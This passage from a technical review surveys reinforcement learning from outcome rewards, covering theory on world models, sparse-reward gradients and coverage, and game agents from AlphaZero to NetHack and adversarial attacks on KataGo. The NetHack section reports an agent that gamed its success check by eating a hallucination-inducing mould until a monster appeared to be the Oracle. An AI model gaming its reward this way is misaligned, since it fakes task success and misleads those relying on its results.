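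Goals with several parts pose a stronger objection to using a single reward. Silver and colleagues hold that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treat methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* disputes this and favours agents that keep their objectives separate, partly on safety grounds. The clearest problem for a single reward arises when a goal limits an average. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible but no more than 2 units of risk a day on average. Calm driving gives 5 trips and 2 units of risk a day, while fast driving gives 9 trips and 3 units, so only calm driving meets the limit. If each taxi instead spends a random half of its days in the garage, calm driving averages 2.5 trips and 1 unit, and fast driving averages 4.5 trips and 1.5 units. Both now meet the limit, so fast driving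 is better because it gives more trips. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward gives the right choice in both cases.

Separate rewards can express more. In the road example, one reward could count uses of the left side on stretch 1 minus uses on stretch 2, and another could count the reverse, with the requirement that neither total is negative. Only the two acceptable policies pass. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), several rewards together can capture any set of deterministic policies. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a more philosophical objection, which is that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up goals whose values are incomparable. (Justice and mercy are possible examples.)

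These objections hardly matter for winning a game or passing a set of software tests, because success means that the finished attempt meets one condition. They matter more for an agent that has to balance many people's interests over a long time.

### What a capable agent must have learned

The existence of a suitable reward is no help to an agent that can't pursue it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it can already pursue many goals. Their answer is a world model, which here means the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. (The term has a wider use too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things researchers call world models.)

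The theorem needs fairly strong assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and probabilities that never change. The agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input. Goals are sequences of subgoals, or either-or combinations of such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or else find an engineer. The depth of a sequence is the number of subgoals in it. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

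Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can reconstruct each transition probability P with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 201, the error is at most about 0.05. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same error bound at a depth of 1,801. So competence at very long tasks requires an accurate model even if the agent often fails. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the better agent's error bound is about 0.003, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned much about the event.

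The reconstruction works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a light 70% of the time. An experimenter asks the agent to press the button 100 times and get the light either at most k times or more than k times. The agent must start with a different action for each alternative, so its first action shows which one it has chosen. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above 70. The experimenter can therefore estimate the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches, without looking inside the network.

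The proof doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent can choose the action most likely to work without representing how likely it is, and Richens and colleagues proved that its policy gives no useful bounds on the probabilities. They also tested a simplified reconstruction method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average reconstruction error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that see only part of the state.

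The result somewhat narrows the disagreement between Silver and LeCun. An agent trained by "model-free" reinforcement learning, in which designers don't build in a world model, must still learn one if it succeeds at long and varied tasks. Richens and colleagues take this as a reason to build world models explicitly, but the theorem is equally compatible with an agent that learns one while maximising a simple reward. The theorem is also mildly encouraging about breadth, because the proof requires success only on a small set of simple goals. An agent that masters those goals has, in principle, enough knowledge of its environment to plan for any other goal there, although the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the knowledge this way.

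The proof assumes an agent that already succeeds and involves no reward or learning algorithm, so none of this is evidence that training will find such an agent. If anything, the theorem suggests that finding one is difficult, since training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment.

### The cost of the first success

A task with 20 two-way choices and a single winning sequence shows how hard learning can be. An agent that chooses at random wins once in 2²⁰ (about a million) attempts on average. Trying sequences without repeats only halves the average number of attempts needed. But if the agent already makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, it wins with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and needs about 8 attempts on average.

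| Chance that each choice is right | Average attempts, 20 choices | Average attempts, 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰ |
| 90% | 8 | 38,000 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 2.7 |

When each step is 90% likely to be right, the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with length, but much more slowly. This is most of the mathematical case for pretraining, which can make each step likely enough to be right that the agent sometimes completes the whole sequence by chance. The exponential growth also makes step-by-step feedback attractive. If a teacher marked each of the 20 choices separately, the agent would know the winning sequence after one attempt, because wherever it was wrong the other option must be right.

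The example is a worst case, because a nearly correct sequence gets the same zero reward as a completely wrong one. A beginner can learn Go from wins and losses much more easily, because a slightly better player wins slightly more often.

### Why a batch of failures gives no signal

An agent without a success can't use the policy gradient to get closer to one. Suppose a policy makes G attempts at a problem, τ₁ to τ_G, with rewards r₁ to r_G and average reward r̄. With the group average as its baseline, the estimated gradient is

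$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where log π(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions in the attempt. If every reward is 0, the average is 0 and so is every term in the sum. Leaving out the baseline changes nothing, because each term is still multiplied by 0. GRPO normally also divides by the spread of the rewards, which is 0 here, but implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the result is again 0. A group in which every attempt succeeds is equally useless, so problems teach the most when the agent sometimes solves them and sometimes doesn't.

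Scoring failures as −1 with no baseline does produce an update, but barely a useful one. It makes each failed attempt less likely, which in the 20-choice task crosses off one sequence in a million. Averaged over everything the policy might try, pushes of this kind cancel out, because probabilities have to sum to 1. The true gradient is tiny as well. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success probability p, it equals

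$$\nabla_\theta J = p\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\mid \text{success}\right]$$

so if p is one in a million, the slope is about a millionth of what a successful attempt would suggest. The problem is a nearly flat landscape, and a different way of counting the same failures doesn't fix it.

Designers can get a signal by also rewarding something other than the outcome. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes this for agents that search for documents before answering a question. Its bonus for finding relevant material adds at most 0.25 to an answer score that runs from 0 to 1. A perfect answer therefore always outranks a worthless one, but two equally bad answers can get different scores, so the group produces an update. But someone has to decide which documents count as progress, and the agent is no longer learning from outcomes alone.

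### One bit per attempt, and how to get more from it

Information theory gives a limit on what a pass-or-fail result can teach. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average information in one result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. At a 1% success rate it is only about 0.08 bits, because the agent nearly always fails and another failure is no surprise. In the 20-choice task, a random attempt yields about 0.00002 bits, and it takes 20 bits to specify the winning sequence. Dividing one by the other gives about a million attempts again.

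However, the limit applies only to the reward, not to everything that happens during an attempt. Two techniques extract more from the same experience without a richer reward.

An agent can learn value estimates, which are predictions of the chance of success from each state. Suppose an agent in a maze once reaches the exit through a certain junction. Its value estimate for the junction rises, and it can then count any later route to the junction as progress, even if that attempt runs out of time before the exit. This lets it combine the first half of a failed attempt with the second half of a successful one. An agent that only raises or lowers the probability of whole attempts can't do this.

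Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that a particular kind of value estimate can replace a human judge of individual steps. The advantage of an action is how much it changes the expected result under some fixed policy. If a program solves 30% of problems from a half-written solution and 45% after a certain next line, the advantage of the line is 0.15. In an environment without randomness, the advantages over a whole attempt add up to the final result minus the estimate at the start. Since every attempt at the problem has the same starting estimate, maximising the sum of advantages is equivalent to maximising the outcome. (The safe form of hint in reward shaping works for much the same reason.)

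An agent should be rewarded for changes in its predicted success rate, not for the rate itself. Jia and colleagues also constructed cases in which using the rate as the reward at every step leads to a worse policy. This can reward an agent for spending time in promising positions instead of finishing. Estimating the changes, or advantages, also takes extra attempts, because it requires restarting from the middle of a solution many times and counting the successes. Such restarts are easy for text and close to impossible for most real-world tasks.

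The other technique is to learn a world model. Every observation helps to train it, including those from failed attempts. A robot that fails a thousand times to open a door can still learn how the handle moves. Once it succeeds and finds out which state earns the reward, it can use the model to plan routes to that state from other states, or to practise on simulated attempts instead of real ones.

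Both techniques still need a first success, because until then value estimates are the same everywhere. An agent can use a world model to predict how to reach states it has never visited, which helps with exploration, but not to predict which of those states will earn a reward. And if nothing observable changes until the end of a task, as in the 20-choice example, the model has no structure to learn.

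### Outcome feedback against step-by-step feedback

Outcome rewards are usually considered easy to obtain but hard to learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that process rewards are easier to hack if the designer gets them wrong. Two theoretical papers suggest that the disadvantage of outcome rewards is much smaller than it looks in some settings and much larger in others.

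Jia and colleagues studied offline learning, in which the agent has a fixed set of recorded attempts and can't collect more. They assume that each attempt's total score is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then passes them to an ordinary algorithm. A shopper could work out the price of each item in the same way from receipts that show only totals, as long as the baskets vary enough. The error in predicting a new policy's return is at most on the order of

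$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{N}}$$

where H is the number of steps, N is the number of attempts and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy visits a state and takes an action there and how often the recorded policy did. So the extra cost of having only outcomes is polynomial in H, where many researchers had expected it to be exponential.

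Surprisingly, C compares single steps, not whole attempts. Suppose 20 two-way choices lead through 20 fixed states, one after another, and the recorded policy chose at random. A new policy that always makes one particular choice in each state has a step ratio of only 2, but its ratio for the complete sequence is 2²⁰. Jia and colleagues showed that overestimated and underestimated step rewards can't cancel out much at well-visited states, because many different beginnings and endings pass through the same state, and errors that cancel in one combination would show up in others.

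For language models, the state is usually defined as the entire text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. The step ratio then becomes the ratio for the whole sequence, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Their conclusion that any gap between outcome and process feedback probably comes from weak algorithms is therefore much more convincing for a board game or a robot than for text.

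An agent that explores for itself must also decide what to try next. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gave an algorithm that does this by optimism. From the combinations of step rewards and value estimates that fit the results so far, it picks the one with the highest predicted return and acts on it. The agent then either gets that return or learns that the prediction was wrong. The algorithm has to fit the rewards and values together, because settling on the rewards first can trap the agent where it collects no useful data.

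The number of attempts this takes is roughly proportional to C_cov H³/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy and C_cov, the coverability, measures how much the situations that different policies can reach vary. The algorithm needs about H times as many attempts as a comparable one with feedback at every step, or about 100 times as many for a 100-step task. That is a large increase, but far smaller than 2¹⁰⁰. However, the general version of the algorithm requires solving an optimisation problem for which no efficient method is known. The paper also gives a simpler version for environments without randomness.

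The same paper gives a two-step example in which the gap is exponential. The agent knows exactly how the environment responds to its actions but doesn't know the reward, which has d parameters. An existing algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in roughly d²/ε² attempts if it sees the reward for each step, but any algorithm that sees only the total needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially in d. Chen and colleagues proved this by showing that the task is as hard as a known problem in which, roughly, the score stays flat unless the agent gets close to a hidden direction in d-dimensional space.

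The two results are consistent because coverability is very large in the two-step example. With step rewards, an algorithm can use the simple form of the reward function to avoid trying everything, but the total hides that form. Learning from outcome rewards can therefore be harder in a short task whose total score hides how the parts contribute than in a long task where many attempts pass through the same situations.

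### Why the starting model matters

For language models, the most relevant theory concerns coverage, the probability that the starting policy gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measured it with the coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which compares the probability of response y to prompt x under the best policy, π*, with its probability under the base model, π_ref. The best policy here is the one that maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the base model. Informally, the coefficient is the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance. In the 20-choice task, it is about a million for a random policy and about 8 for one that gets each choice right 90% of the time.

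Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of responses a checker has to score from the number the algorithm has to generate. Poor coverage doesn't have to increase the number scored. For an earlier algorithm, XPO, which is designed to find informative responses, that number depends on the complexity of the policy and not on coverage. But Foster and colleagues proved that any algorithm in their framework must either score a sizeable fraction of all possible responses or generate a number of responses that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to exponentially large limits set by β and the number of parameters.

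In their proof, only one response is good, and the algorithm isn't told which. It can search blindly through the possible settings of the model, which takes exponentially many tries, or it can keep sampling from the base model until the response appears. They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that generates many responses but scores only those that differ enough from earlier ones. This would be very useful if each score required a laboratory experiment. It saves much less when checking answers takes almost no compute compared with generating them, as is often the case in mathematics.

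The theorem covers only a simple family of policies, similar to a network in which only the last layer can change, and its proof uses one prompt. With many prompts, an agent might learn from easy problems first and so improve its coverage of harder ones. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and it is probably the best hope for getting far beyond the base model with outcome rewards.

Feedback or exploration at the level of single steps can relax the requirement. Foster and colleagues show that, if the best policy has a suitable form, an agent that explores token by token needs good coverage only of each next token, not of complete answers. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) similarly concludes that training with outcome rewards runs into what it calls a base model barrier, while process rewards only require the base model to give a reasonable probability to the next correct token after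 a partly correct answer. For a base model that picks uniformly among k tokens, that probability is 1/k however long the answer is, while its chance of producing one particular N-token answer is 1/kᴺ.

### What the theory guarantees on new problems

Even if training succeeds, the agent may have learned only the problems it practised on. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived guarantees against this for language models trained with verifiable rewards. These are the first for such training that are strong enough to mean something, although earlier researchers had managed it for pretraining. The reasoning is that a small change to a model can't memorise many answers. If a change takes C bits to write down and the model practised on m problems, its accuracy on new problems from the same source is, with high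 probability, lower than its training accuracy by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2 + 2\log C + \log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where δ is now the chance that the guarantee fails, and the model makes enough attempts at each problem to measure its training accuracy well. With 10,000 problems and a 5% chance of failure, a 1,000-bit change gives a gap of at most 19 percentage points, and a 100-bit change gives 6.

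Ordinary training changes far too many numbers for this to work, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a model with outcome rewards in the usual way. They then trained a second copy to imitate it while changing as few as one number, and rounded the result. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the original's performance on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracies were 9–51% above those of the base models.

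That so much of the improvement fits into so small a change suggests that the base model already had most of the required ability. This supports the claim about starting from a pretrained model, but not the claim about training from scratch. The guarantee is also limited to new problems from the same source. For a different kind of problem, Zhu and colleagues need a fresh set with known answers, and they are then measuring the model's accuracy rather than predicting it from its training.

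## Agents trained from scratch in games and simulated worlds

Games provide the cleanest tests of whether outcome rewards alone can train an agent from scratch. A game has a clear result, a computer can play it millions of times, and researchers can list exactly what human help an agent received. These tests leave little doubt that outcome rewards can produce superhuman skill without human examples. There is much less evidence that they can produce broad capability, and most of it comes from agents whose rewards also included hints about how to succeed.

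### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Between 2016 and 2019 DeepMind built four programs, each with less human knowledge than the one before.

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, was first trained to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. Its input was a set of hand-designed features of the board, and it evaluated positions partly by playing quick simulated games to the end. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the human games, the hand-designed features and the quick simulated games.

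AlphaZero dropped knowledge specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training examples from each position. The same isn't true of chess, where pawns only move forwards, so AlphaZero didn't use this technique in any of its games. MuZero then learned a model to use in place of the rules when looking ahead.

| Where human knowledge can enter | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
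|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network design | Suited to a grid | Suited to a grid | Suited to a grid | Suited to a grid or screen |
| Rules or simulator | Exact rules, symmetries, hand-built simulated games | Exact rules, symmetries | Exact rules | Rules for running real games and listing legal moves, but not for looking ahead |
| Observations and actions | Hand-designed features | Stones on the board | Pieces on the board, plus facts such as castling rights | The same, or the screen and controls of an Atari console |
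| Choice of tasks | Go | Go | Go, chess, shogi | Those games and 57 Atari games |
| Reward | Win or loss | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss | The same, or points in Atari games |
| Initial data | Expert human games | None | None | None |

The big changes are in the initial data and the use of the rules.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three things that AlphaZero's search got from the rules: the position after each move, the legal moves in that position, and whether the game had ended. MuZero's search instead uses a network that turns the current position into a list of numbers and predicts how the list changes after each imagined move. These numbers only have to lead to good predictions of the moves, the result and any immediate reward, so they don't have to resemble a board.

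MuZero could plan without the rules of the game, but it still trained in a perfect simulator, which also supplied the legal moves for each turn it actually played.

### One AlphaZero training cycle

AlphaZero uses a single network that takes a position and outputs a probability for every move, p, and a value, v, the predicted result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Training repeats the following cycle.

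1. The program searches from the current position with 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of imagined moves until it reaches a position that is new to the search. At each step it picks the move with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here Q is the average value the search has found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the move, and c is a constant. The network evaluates the new position, and the program updates the averages along the line.

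2. The program plays a real move, choosing each one in proportion to its visits. Some added noise ensures variety.
3. It continues for both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
4. It stores every position in the game with two targets: the shares of visits that the search gave to each move, π, and the result z from the point of view of the player to move.
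5. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the squared term measures the error in the predicted result, the logarithmic term measures the mismatch between p and π, and the last term keeps the parameters small.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. After 100 simulations, the search has visited them 60, 30 and 10 times and found average values of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. With c equal to 1, the exploration bonus is about 0.1 for each move, so the scores are roughly 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, and the next simulation tries B. By the end, the visits might be 160, 600 and 40, which makes the network's new target 20%, 75% and 5%. If the network had valued the position at 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the value error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and training raises the network's value for the position.

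This arrangement avoids much of the credit assignment problem. In REINFORCE, a win makes every move in the game more likely, including the blunders. In AlphaZero, the result directly trains only the value prediction. The search uses those predictions to compare moves, which gives the network a detailed target for every position even though the only reward is a single number at the end of the game. A blunder in a won game can therefore still become less likely.

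At the start of training, the network's value estimates are noise, and the only reliable information comes from simulations that reach the end of a game. The network probably learns to judge positions near the end first, then earlier ones. Search also matters a great deal after training. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives the complete program an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for the network alone, without search. A 200-point Elo lead predicts a score of about 75%.

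### Match results and the amount of practice

The results below come from the AlphaGo Zero paper, the 2017 AlphaZero preprint, and its final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). The figures for how many practice games AlphaZero played come from the preprint.

| Program | Self-play games | Opponent | Result |
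|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo, as it played Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60–40 |

The 100–0 score exaggerates the benefit of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design were worth about 600 Elo points each. A fairer comparison is AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features.

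The AlphaGo Zero paper also compares self-play with pure imitation. A network of the same design, trained on human games, predicted professionals' moves better and started out as the stronger player. The self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours of training, so human examples weren't needed for the strongest play in Go.

The chess result was less one-sided than early headlines suggested. In the preprint's 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest, but each side had a fixed minute per move, and critics objected that this and other settings handicapped Stockfish. In the later match, which gave each side three hours plus 15 seconds a move, AlphaZero was still clearly better, but its lead fell from the equivalent of about 100 Elo points to about 50.

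AlphaZero trained quickly only because it played many games in parallel. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, but Silver and colleagues generated the games on 5,000 specialised chips, and one chip would have needed more than two years. AlphaZero played 44 million games in training, while a person who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games. On Atari, where it trained a separate network for each game, its median score was about 20 times a human tester's, with random play counted as zero. That took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version trained on a hundredth as many frames still reached about seven times the human score.

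Most Atari games award points frequently, so those points are not outcome rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must avoid several dangers before earning anything, MuZero scored zero. This illustrates the problem of the first success, since an agent cannot learn from rewards until it earns one. Agent57, a DeepMind program from 2020, beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games tested, including Montezuma's Revenge, but it needed a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

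*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that "it is possible to be general *and* strong". "General" here describes the algorithm rather than any single trained player. Later chess programs combined hand-built search with learning. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its search in 2020, trained its networks partly on games played by an open-source copy of AlphaZero, and in 2024 removed its hand-written evaluation of positions entirely. This fits the bitter lesson fairly well, although Stockfish kept its specialised search.

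### Landmark agents that had more than the result

Three other famous systems often appear alongside AlphaZero as evidence for learning from scratch. Each had some kind of help that AlphaZero did without.

AlphaStar reached the top rank in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, above 99.8% of active players. It was rewarded mainly for winning, but it first trained to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. It also earned bonuses for following the order in which a human player had constructed buildings and units, and a penalty kept it close to the policy it had learned by imitation. In the team's comparisons, a version without human data was far weaker than one trained only to imitate. StarCraft hides much of the map and gives the player a huge number of possible actions, so random play almost never finds a coherent strategy.

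OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019, started from random networks and learned through self-play, practising for the equivalent of about 45,000 years before the match. But it had a shaped reward, with points for kills, gold, experience and destroyed buildings. Scripts made some decisions, such as which items to buy, and it played with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

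OpenAI tested the effect of shaped rewards, which are extra rewards for progress toward winning, in a simpler, one-against-one version of Dota. An agent rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly than one with shaped rewards and reached a semi-professional level, below OpenAI's best agent. This is some of the most direct evidence on shaped rewards, and it suggests that in this case they mainly sped up learning. Leaving them out could have hurt much more in the full game, which is longer and requires teamwork.

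DreamerV3 came closest to breadth. Danijar Hafner and colleagues released it in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2025. The algorithm learns a world model, then improves its policy on experience simulated by that model. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, from robot control to Atari, though again with a separate agent for each. Its most famous result came in Minecraft, where it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds without human examples.

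People had built most of the steps toward a diamond into the reward in that experiment, but DreamerV3 had to learn how to carry out each one. It earned a point the first time in each episode that it reached any of 12 milestones, which included collecting a log, making a wooden pickaxe, smelting iron and, last, finding a diamond. If an untrained agent had a 10% chance of reaching each milestone after the one before, it would find a diamond about once in a trillion attempts, so the points for the earlier milestones probably mattered a great deal.

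Hafner's later work moved further from learning from scratch. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to find diamonds entirely from recordings, including human play recorded with its keyboard and mouse actions, and practised only inside its own world model.

### NetHack, where rules beat learning

NetHack is a text-based game from 1987. The player has to descend through about 50 randomly generated dungeon levels, find an amulet and escape with it. A player who dies starts over in a new dungeon, and winning takes tens of thousands of turns.

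The 2021 NetHack Challenge was open to both trained networks and hand-written programs. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner's median score was 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category, which also relied heavily on hand-written rules. No entry came close to finishing the game, and people who win it score 6.98 million on average.

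The winning program contained explicit strategies for exploring, fighting and healing, and its rules for eating made a large difference. A programmer can write "pray when fainting from hunger, but not too often" in a few lines, but a learning agent has to discover this rule through individual key presses. It has 113 to choose from, and the benefit may come hundreds of turns later.

The learning agents trained on the game's running score rather than on the outcome alone. No agent had ever won, so a reward for winning would have been zero every time. The score is a poor measure of progress, because an agent can collect points by killing weak monsters on the first level. Some entries kept vulnerable characters near the top of the dungeon, where many of them starved.

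In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) tried to close the gap by training networks to imitate the winning program. With reinforcement learning added, their agent beat earlier neural agents, but they concluded that scaling alone would not match the best hand-written programs.

Learned agents have since improved with much more training and better-chosen rewards. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), agents were still improving after 30 billion training samples. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues trained an agent for 40 billion steps. They replaced the score with a reward for revealing new parts of the map and added rewards for going back up a level, wearing better armour, eating and gaining experience. A high-level policy repeatedly sets the weight of each reward, and a low-level policy chooses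 actions based on the current weights. The agent reached several early landmarks more consistently than any previous agent.

Matthews and colleagues attribute the two-level design's gain to better exploration. Surprisingly, better long-term planning didn't seem to contribute, since the agent did about equally well whether the high-level policy gave distant rewards a lot of weight or fairly little. Their method is useful, but it makes progress by giving the agent more hints.

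NetHack was still unsolved as of early 2026. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* states that no approach, including language models, had made significant progress towards finishing it. The post attributes this partly to the interface, which hides some of the game from agents and restricts their actions. According to *LuckyMera* (2023), a hand-written program called BotHack won an older version, mostly through an exploit that no longer works. This slightly corrects Matthews and colleagues' statement that only people have ever won.

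Even a clear success check can reward the wrong thing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a NetHack agent that had to find a character called the Oracle, and succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of attempts. The agent had learned to eat a mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster's appearance change at random. Sooner or later a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, and the program recorded a success. (This agent also trained on a learned reward for apparent progress.)

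### How to beat a superhuman Go program

AlphaZero's successors in Go have a different weakness. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary by rewarding it for beating a fixed version of KataGo, a leading open-source program that learned through self-play. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using less than 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo.

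The adversary was not a strong player in general. Its main strategy was to let KataGo form a large circular group of stones and then surround it. KataGo apparently misjudged these groups as safe until it was too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The strategy also worked to some extent against other Go programs that had never played the adversary.

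The most likely explanation is that in self-play, an agent meets only the positions that its own style of play produces. If neither side builds circular groups, training doesn't correct the agent's value estimates for them. Those estimates can be excellent on average over billions of ordinary positions and still be badly wrong for a rare kind of position.

Attempts to fix this weakness have been only partly successful. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training KataGo on examples of the attack, repeatedly training it against new adversaries, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Newly trained adversaries still won 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same circular pattern, which suggests that the programs had learned to defend against particular examples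 but not against the pattern in general.

These results are compatible with the claim that self-play produces superhuman strength against ordinary opponents, but they show that a strong agent can still be unreliable, even in a closed world with exact rules and a perfect reward. An agent for open-ended work would face far more unfamiliar situations than a Go program does.

### Agents tested on unseen tasks

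AlphaZero only had to play the game it had practised. Three projects tested whether training one agent on a huge variety of tasks could make it competent at new ones.

XLand, which DeepMind presented in 2021, is a family of three-dimensional worlds with ramps, platforms and movable objects. A program generates the landscape and the goals, such as "hold the purple cube" or "be near the yellow sphere and out of sight of the other player". The final agents trained on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The training system continually chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent, and later generations of agents learned partly from earlier ones.

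DeepMind then tested the agents on games that people had designed and kept out of training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward on almost all of them, though that is a weak test of skill. When they didn't know what to do, they tended to move objects around until the goal was met and then stop. This is a useful general habit, but it falls far short of understanding each game. The reward was also fairly dense, because an agent scored for every moment its goal held.

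AdA (Adaptive Agent) extended this work in 2023. Its worlds had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch, and more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. AdA got several attempts at each task and carried a memory from one attempt to the next, but its parameters didn't change at test time. Training had rewarded it across all the attempts, so it had learned to experiment early and use what it found later. On unseen, human-designed tasks, it improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as human players.

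AdA is the strongest evidence of flexibility in an agent trained from scratch, because it learned unfamiliar rules within minutes rather than repeating a practised skill. But it did so after a vast amount of training, and all the tasks shared the same physics, controls, types of object and language for stating goals. The figure of 10⁴⁰ possible tasks mostly reflects how many ways a program can combine a limited number of parts.

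*Kinetix* (2024) used a simpler two-dimensional world that runs very fast. Each task contains a random arrangement of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters, and the agent always has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. This goal is an outcome, but training also used a bonus for bringing the two shapes closer. Depending on the arrangement, the same goal can require walking, driving, throwing or solving a small mechanical puzzle.

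After billions of interactions with random tasks, the agent could solve many human-designed tasks without further training. It failed on many others, but it was a good starting point for learning them. With some practice on a single hard task, it could solve cases that an agent starting from scratch never solved.

The Kinetix agent shows one way to address the coverage problem without human examples, at least in a small world. A pretrained language model gets its early successes from human text, but the Kinetix agent got them from earlier training with rewards on random tasks. This gives some support to the from-scratch claim, although somebody still has to provide tasks that lead from easy to hard.

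### A learning rule that no one wrote

People designed the learning algorithms in all these systems. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues automated part of that work in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025).

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses a formula to update the policy from experience. In work by Oh and colleagues, a second network replaces that formula. It takes as input a stretch of an agent's experience, including its actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent's policy and predictions. Some of these predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the system can discover useful quantities other than the standard value estimate. Many agents learn at once in different games while an outer process adjusts the second network so that agents following its targets earn more reward.

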